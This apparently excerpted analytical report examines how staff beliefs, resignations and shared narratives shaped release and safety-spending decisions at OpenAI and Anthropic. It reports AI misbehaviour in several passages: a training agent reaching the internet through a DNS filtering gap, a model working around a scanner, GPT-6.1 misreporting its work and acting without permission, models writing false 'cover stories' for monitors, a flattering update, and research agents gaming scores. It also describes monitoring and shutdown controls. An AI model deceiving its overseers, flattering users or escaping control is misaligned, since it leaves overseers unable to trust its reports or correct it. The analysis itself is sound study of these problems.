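The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty keeps them there for a while, which gives voice time to work. The possibility of exit also makes managers listen, so a researcher with other job offers gets a better hearing.

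But exit can drain an organization of the people most likely to complain. Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even as they lost freight to lorries. Competition didn't force them to improve because the most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining, while state support let the railways survive without their business. Similarly, a rich lab can replace a worried researcher who leaves with someone who doesn't share the worry.

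Suppose ten employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The two most worried then resign.

| | All ten | The eight who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 13.9% | 7.4% |
| Median estimate | 7.5% | 5% |
| People who say 20% or more | 3 | 1 |

The mean has almost halved, though nobody changed their mind. A lab that surveyed its staff before and after might report that staff had become more confident in its safety work. It can avoid this error by comparing only the people who answered both surveys, whose answers here would show no change.

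These departures can lead to others. Suppose people resign once their estimate is more than 12 points above the group's mean. The employee at 20% was about 6 points above the original mean and felt fairly normal. After the two departures, the gap is 12.6 points, so that employee leaves too, and the mean falls to 5.6%.

Dissenters who stay may stop voicing their disagreement. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave in to a wrong majority about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly as when the majority was unanimous. The employee at 20% has lost two such allies.

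OpenAI's safety staff may have gone through something like this. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left. There are no comparable surveys of staff beliefs from before and after, so nobody knows how the average view changed. Hiring may have replaced some of those who left, since Korbak, Wang and Balesni all joined or returned later.

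People who leave a lab also take their beliefs elsewhere. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their departure probably made OpenAI less worried about risk on average and created a company that was more worried. Such moves change which company has cautious people involved in its release decisions, even if the average level of worry across the field stays the same.

A resignation removes a dissenting voice from a lab, but it can also give others an argument to examine if the person leaving explains it well. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. That week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in The New York Times about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. Colleagues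 who disagreed with Hitzig could answer her argument and regulators could investigate it, while Sharma's letter contained no claim they could check.

Hirschman saw a special difficulty with leaving an organization whose output affects everyone. An employee who quits an AI lab still lives in the world it helps to shape, unlike a customer who gives up on a bad restaurant. Such employees may stay because they think things would get even worse without them. Hirschman thought this made people slow to leave exactly when a public resignation would do the most good. This is the same reasoning as the race argument, applied to one person's career, and it is just as hard to test.

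### The case for limits on disclosure

Labs hold some information that nobody should publish, including working attacks on software that millions of people use, details that would help someone build a biological weapon, and a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). A sincere employee who released a log to prove that a model was dangerous could also show people how to misuse it.

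Trade secrets are a harder case because keeping them also protects profits. But someone who worries about a race has an extra reason to keep them, since a leaked training method helps every rival go faster. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's review, and it was plausible but also convenient for the company.

Trust also matters for safety work. An engineer who expects internal messages to leak to the press will write fewer frank ones, and a company that can't control where its records go is less likely to give them to evaluators. In its statement on the dismissals, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

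The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose 20 people know a secret that is better kept, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to reveal it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who makes the worst mistake may decide for everybody.

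The same arithmetic favours wide access when the public does need to know. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of speaking up about a real danger, there is again a 64% chance that someone will. If the lab restricts the information to three people, the chance falls to 14%, so tighter secrecy makes both harmful leaks and necessary warnings less likely.

The best approach is probably to let employees raise concerns with a limited audience. They can show dangerous evidence to a regulator or to an evaluator with clearance without publishing it. The law only partly supports this. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Staff therefore depend on the company's own rules when they talk to the outsiders who understand the evidence best.

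Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out those rules. The research leader wrote in the memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. A written list of approved contacts, with examples of what staff may and may not share, would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a vague ban. It would also let an employee show afterwards that a conversation was allowed.

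## How shared stories have affected release decisions

Employees who want to change a release decision benefit from knowing what past ones depended on. A shared story affected a decision if people with the same evidence but a different story would probably have chosen differently. If something else, such as a launch date or a bad test result, would have led to the same choice anyway, the story only described the decision. The table answers the same four questions for six decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

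| Decision | Shared story | Evidence in hand | Who objected | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back GPT-2 (2019) | Labs should practise caution before AGI arrives | Convincing samples, no known misuse | Outside researchers | Mostly the story |
| Launch GPT-4o (May 2024) | Releasing models in steps is the safe way to learn | About a week of tests | Safety staff | The launch date |
| Update GPT-4o (April 2025) | The main danger is malicious users, and happy users mean a good model | Good measurements, uneasy testers | A few expert testers | A rule that ranked measurements above impressions |
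| Restrict Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Defenders need a head start | Working attacks on widely used software | Outside critics | Test results and the story |
| Pause training (September 2026) | A sealed and monitored model is safe to train | An agent had reached the internet | Nobody publicly | The failure of a written assumption |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Misbehaving agents are a danger in themselves | Worse alignment results than its predecessor | OpenAI's researchers | Test results, under a stricter standard |

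### GPT-2 as a rehearsal

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening line with several paragraphs of passable prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but OpenAI at first released only a version less than a tenth of that size. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

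The company had samples that read well and a belief that labs should get used to holding things back before a truly dangerous model came along, but it had no evidence of misuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

Many outside researchers complained that they couldn't check the results and accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing. That weakened the case for waiting, since a malicious group with the same budget could have done it too.

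By November OpenAI also had results from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

OpenAI may have announced its fears so loudly because it wanted publicity. It set up a profit-making arm that March but later gave the whole model away, so commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation for the delay. No law required the delay, and researchers normally published their models, so a lab that didn't see GPT-2 as practice for AGI would probably have released it in February. This makes it the clearest case of a story changing a decision. Whether the delay did any good is unknown. Little misuse followed, which could mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never dangerous.

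### GPT-4o and the party invitations

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model built to talk with users in real time, on 13 May 2024. The company had recently introduced new tests for catastrophic risks, and had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. That July The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set, and quoted one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

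A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o medium risk at most, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. If the rating was right, a slower test would have led to the same launch. The staff were complaining about what would have happened if the rating had been wrong. With the launch date set and the guests invited, an alarming result on the last day would have been very hard to act on, and tired people had little time to check their work.

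Competition best explains why OpenAI launched on 13 May. Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before it. Iterative deployment gave staff a general reason to release models, but no reason to prefer 13 May to 13 June. The story fit the decision and probably made people more comfortable with it, but there is no sign that it determined the timing.

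### The update that flattered users

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented of these cases because OpenAI explained its mistake in detail. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

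OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery, and nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem in the hands-on tests. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' concerns, and within days said this had been "the wrong call".

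The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. Suppose one update in five has a serious flaw of this kind, and user trials go well 90% of the time whether or not the model has the flaw. A good trial result then leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed models and 15% of sound ones. Flawed models that make testers uneasy and sound models that do so would each make up 12% of updates (0.2 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.15). The testers' unease therefore raises the chance of a flaw to 50%, but a team that counts only measurements would still estimate 20%.

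Boisjoly had faced a similar rule before the Challenger launch. At OpenAI, the rule followed from the company's idea of what was dangerous. Most of the safety tests that could stop a launch covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. It did not test for flattery before launches, although its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. People who worried more about well-meaning users would probably have built such a test, so the shared story did affect the release, even if nobody mentioned catastrophic risk when they approved the update.

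Commercial interest also favored release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and people come back to a product they enjoy. The company's account doesn't mention growth targets or a deadline, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision came from a wish to please customers and how much from a sincere belief that customers know what helps them.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite that speed in its favor. But some users asked the flattering model for personal advice that weekend, a use OpenAI admitted it had not treated as a main concern.

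The company then changed its rule about evidence and promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on impressions if necessary, even when the measurements looked good.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the general public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many software flaws as possible first.

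There was strong evidence that Mythos Preview could carry out serious cyberattacks. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could build working attacks on some of them. Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

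Some critics suspected that Anthropic had limited the release as marketing. The security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could spot several of the same flaws when given the relevant piece of code. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead in every respect, but finding the right piece of code in a large program is much of the work. Other critics thought that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. Its price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, so a shortage may well have mattered. But if computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic could have raised the price further or run a waiting list. Instead, it gave away up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws.

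Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so its leaders had to judge for themselves how to respond to the test results.

OpenAI and Anthropic made different release choices on similar evidence, which suggests that their stories about release mattered. In September OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for cyberattacks but released it that week with stronger safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI decided five months after Anthropic, when it had seen Anthropic's example and defenders had already had some of their head start.

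### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the tighter safeguards it announced on 18 August 2026 to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

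OpenAI also adopted a rule for alarms, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run.

The August pause required some judgment because Astra's rating was still uncertain, although the break-in had already happened. Outside pressure may have influenced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to get through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also pointed to how its researchers would have reacted without a pause. If he was right,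 the staff's view of the danger could have influenced executives who didn't fully share it.

The September pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task with an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

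In its safety case, OpenAI had explicitly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company conceded in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that the episode had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. The second assumption held up better, as monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

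According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. That seems to be well over an hour longer than the August rule allowed. The company stopped only the affected run at first, then extended the pause to its other leading models. It lifted the pause on 1 October, after adding two independent layers of network blocking.

One question to a chatbot did little harm, and staff could have filed it as a near miss that ended well, as NASA's managers did with falling foam. Instead, OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for up to 11 days. Competition can't explain the pause, because OpenAI described it as a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Fear of a second scandal is a better rival explanation, because hiding another escape two months after the first would have been disastrous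 if discovered. Legal risk may have added to that fear, although California's $1 million fine for breaking a published framework is tiny next to the cost of idle computers.

The failed assumption is still the simplest explanation for the pause. Staff had stated in advance what had to be true for training to be safe, so nobody had to prove that the agent was dangerous before stopping. A lab with a less alarming story might have resumed training sooner, but probably no lab could have kept relying on that safety case without closing the gap.

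### What the new review steps require

In November the company set out requirements for moving a model from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. At each step, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 explains that reviewers rely on different evidence at each stage.

The company doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm during research, so it has its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher didn't include a way to stop it in the experiment.

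Staff use is riskier in one respect, because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before staff get access, testers replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. This kind of test responds to a problem with the long-task model that OpenAI had withdrawn from staff. That model had openly described the steps it was taking to get around a scanner, and OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

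Public release of the most capable models also requires outside testing and a second review of the alerts from staff use. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

These steps give staff who doubt a model more chances to object before launch, when a release is easier to stop. But OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

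### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told him it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

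Earlier that month, OpenAI had released Astra despite its danger rating. That is consistent with its decision on GPT-6.1 if the two models raised different concerns. OpenAI mainly had to stop people from misusing Astra, and it judged its safeguards good enough. The problem with GPT-6.1 was how the model behaved towards an honest user, which a filter that blocks hackers doesn't address.

Test results explain most of this decision, but they could stop the launch only because OpenAI treated them as grounds for stopping it. In April 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. After the flattery episode, it promised to let such problems block a launch, and after the Hugging Face break-in, it had a vivid example of what misbehaving agents could do. Before these events, OpenAI might well have released GPT-6.1 with the same scores and happy trial users. This is a guess, because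 OpenAI has published neither the scores nor the pass mark.

Other motives are also plausible. An agent that lies about its work is a poor product, and business customers would have noticed. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company in August 2025, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. The pause in training and evaluation, still in force on 28 September, may also have made an October launch harder, though the company didn't give that as a reason. Competition would have favoured releasing a stronger model, so other considerations outweighed it.

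The outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and some way to establish how companies make them. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a high standard or the model was bad enough to fail any standard.

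### The split of November 2026

By late November the argument had moved to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

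The employees knew that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Sources said that in internal tests, advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That would undermine the test results behind the GPT-6.1 decision, because a model that can fool its testers may pass tests it should fail.

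Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared their leaders would choose profit over safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarizes the same reporting, describes leaders as focused on growth, investment and the race with China. But in public, executives say much the same about the risks as their staff do. Sam Altman, for example, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. So the two groups may disagree less about the danger than about what to do and how soon.

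Researchers and executives may also disagree because they see different evidence. Researchers read the raw logs, while executives mostly get summaries, as William Lucas did before the Challenger launch. Or executives may give more weight to rivals, revenue and the benefits of release, which their job requires them to consider. A lab could test which explanation is right by showing both groups the same logs and privately asking each person to estimate the risk. If the estimates then agreed, missing information would be the main cause of the disagreement.

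The story has many sources for reporting of this kind, but few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and some were outsiders. The reporting is good evidence that a serious dispute exists, but not of how many people are on each side.

Both companies responded with examples of restraint. OpenAI pointed to new requirements that may slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model, which allowed time for more security, and might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither reply shows whether the executives would accept a much longer delay.

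One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Someone who mainly fears malicious customers could reasonably support that, but it would do much less to reassure someone who fears the model itself, because staff would still use the model. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

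The proposal would also make future decisions harder to study. OpenAI had to explain the flattering update because millions of people had used it, and the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 made news because customers expected a new model. If a lab never plans to release its best model, outsiders will have no launch date to prompt them to ask what its staff believed about the danger.

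## How shared stories affect spending on safety

A lab that never releases its best model must still decide how many people and how much computing power to devote to making it safe. These decisions are harder to study than releases, because labs publish few figures and each lab chooses what to count as safety.

### What counts as safety work

Training a model to be honest about what it has done makes it both safer and a better product. Suppose a lab spends 4% of its research computing on looking for hidden goals in its models, work with no obvious commercial use. Another 10% goes to training models to follow instructions and report their work honestly, and the remaining 86% to making them more capable. The lab could truthfully report that safety gets either 4% or 14%.

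Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule for labs that agree to slow down. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, so this lab could claim only 4% as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities, because companies under a limit would have a reason to relabel their projects. Westover and Sheffield concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. The strict rule suits a slowdown agreement, but it understates safety spending because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable.

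Dean and Larsen think that auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm the slowdown in their hypothetical example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. It probably wouldn't show whether a lab spends 3% or 6% on safety.

### The few published figures

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures on safety spending. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how the company tracks its use of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the results for 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can do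 safety research.

The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, and it excludes computing power used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If Anthropic did the same, safety research would get about 3% of its total computing power.

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't show the total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This caution is fair, since a researcher who spends a week reading transcripts uses very little computing power. But computing power is easier to check than effort. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to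 AI research.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. This is OpenAI's best-known recent figure, but it doesn't measure the share of the company's computing that goes to safety research. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2% to the total. Monitoring also protects against the models a lab already has, while much safety research aims to make later ones safer.

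It is hard to tell from financial figures how much AI labs spend on safety. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. Its breakdown separates research computing from other costs but has no category for safety. Staff numbers are even rougher. In March, the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. That estimate depends on whether an engineer who builds misuse filters for a product counts as safety staff.

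### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and said the work would take "scientific and technical breakthroughs", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

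Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

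The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure is close to what OpenAI meant by "secured", the team's share of the company's computing would have been:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
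|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The shares would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, a company that kept the more generous version of this promise could have been giving the team only slightly more than 1% of its computing power by 2025.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, office politics explains only why the shortage got worse. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike complained publicly that his team had been "sailing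 against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other jobs. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would merge the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by describing an approach that relied much more on testing models in development than on theories about making future ones safe.

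That approach fits iterative deployment, which OpenAI had endorsed before it created the team, so Altman and Brockman didn't invent it to excuse the team's end. But they gave this explanation after the team had been short of chips for months, and competing demands for chips could also have caused the shortage, so the explanation doesn't show that a belief in testing caused it. The team's quarterly chip allocation would have given outsiders better evidence of what the lab's leaders believed than either the 2023 announcement or the 2024 explanation.

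### Work spread across the company

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving all seven members to other roles. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. OpenAI itself said the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). A count of safety staff would fall by up to seven under OpenAI's description, but perhaps not at all under Platformer's.

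A larger dispute followed that summer over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams were responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

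There is a good case for having specialists sit with the engineers. They can get a problem fixed quickly, while a central team can become a place where warnings are easy to file and ignore. But each specialist sees only part of the risk, which is how a hidden profile begins.

Spreading safety work across teams also makes spending on it harder to track. Staff and reporters notice when a company closes a team of 25, but may not notice if ten other teams each spend a little less time on safety. OpenAI's total effort may well have grown, given the cost of its new monitoring. To find out, someone would have to apply the same definition of safety work before and after each reorganization.

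### If AI will soon do the research

Leaders who expect AI to do most alignment research within a few years have good reason to spend on tools for automating it. They would pay for chips to run AI agents, tests the agents can use to check whether a method worked, and monitors that catch them cheating. A slow project led by people looks like a poor investment if agents could soon finish it in a week.

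The best evidence for this plan comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Fortune reported in 2024 that Kirchner was among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. The team used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked its score and then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

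The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' methods overtook the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

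Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, plus the cost of the training chips, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, while people proposed about four ideas for each failure. If all the ideas were equally good and the scores differed only by random error, the best of 150 would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. The results on unseen tests suggest that the agents' methods worked, but they don't show that the agents had better ideas than people.

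In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This offers some hope that each model can help align the next. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

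The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are most dangerous on problems where people can't reliably judge the answer, because nobody would notice the mistakes.

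The agents also relied on the field's existing approaches. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from the leading research on the subject. A lab that hands its research to such agents may explore its existing ideas very thoroughly but few new ones.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents failures that people had already defined and built tests for. Choosing which problems to pursue and which methods to try takes what researchers call taste. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton examined whether models can judge AI safety research proposals.

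*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can write good proposals themselves. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using the literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with papers published in 2026. The models used each field's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them furthest below human papers on chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. Those ideas may have been bad, but the experts belong to the field whose judgment the models failed to match. If the field has a shared blind spot, its experts would also give a low rating to a good idea that the field overlooks.

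The agents that worked on alignment failures may have done better because they saw a score after each attempt, while the models in *IdeaTaste* had only the literature. If so, labs can already automate alignment research where a quick test shows whether a method works, but they still need people to choose the approach where no such test exists.

A lab that automates only the testable part could badly misjudge its progress. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster through a flaw that tests can measure, and an independent 20% chance of causing one through a flaw they can't. The total risk is 36%. If agents cut the first figure to 2%, the total falls to about 22%. The lab's charts would show a 90% drop in risk, but the total would have fallen by only about 40%. No further work on the measurable flaw could bring the total below 20%.

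### Two other accounts of where safety comes from

Some people at the labs expect to learn how to make AI safe mainly by using it. Others think the field needs new science before anyone builds much stronger systems. The table shows what a lab that fully accepted each view would probably fund.

| | AI will soon do the research | Safety comes from use | Safety needs new science first |
|---|---|---|---|
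| First priority | Research agents, benchmarks and monitors for the agents | Testing, staged access, monitoring and incident response | Long studies of how models work and how to control stronger ones |
| Likely to go short | Slow research led by people | Research on systems that don't exist yet | Quick fixes for current products |
| Evidence against it | Agents' fixes fail on problems that have no test | A failure too large to correct afterwards | Simple fixes keep working as models get stronger |

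Labs combine these views. The Superalignment team believed that the field needed breakthroughs and hoped to get many of them from an automated researcher. A short timeline can also lead people to decide against long studies, even if they believe that the science is missing.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe its present approaches can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if those approaches can't. Two employees could therefore agree on every number in the safety budget and still disagree about whether the money buys much safety.

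A lab that wants to spend more on safety has to decide what to cut. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the extra computing power can come from capabilities research or from customers. The better source depends largely on how much customers would gain once the lab finished developing its most advanced AI. If they would gain a lot, taking computing power from them now loses less value than delaying the research. If they would gain less, the lab should cut capabilities research as well.

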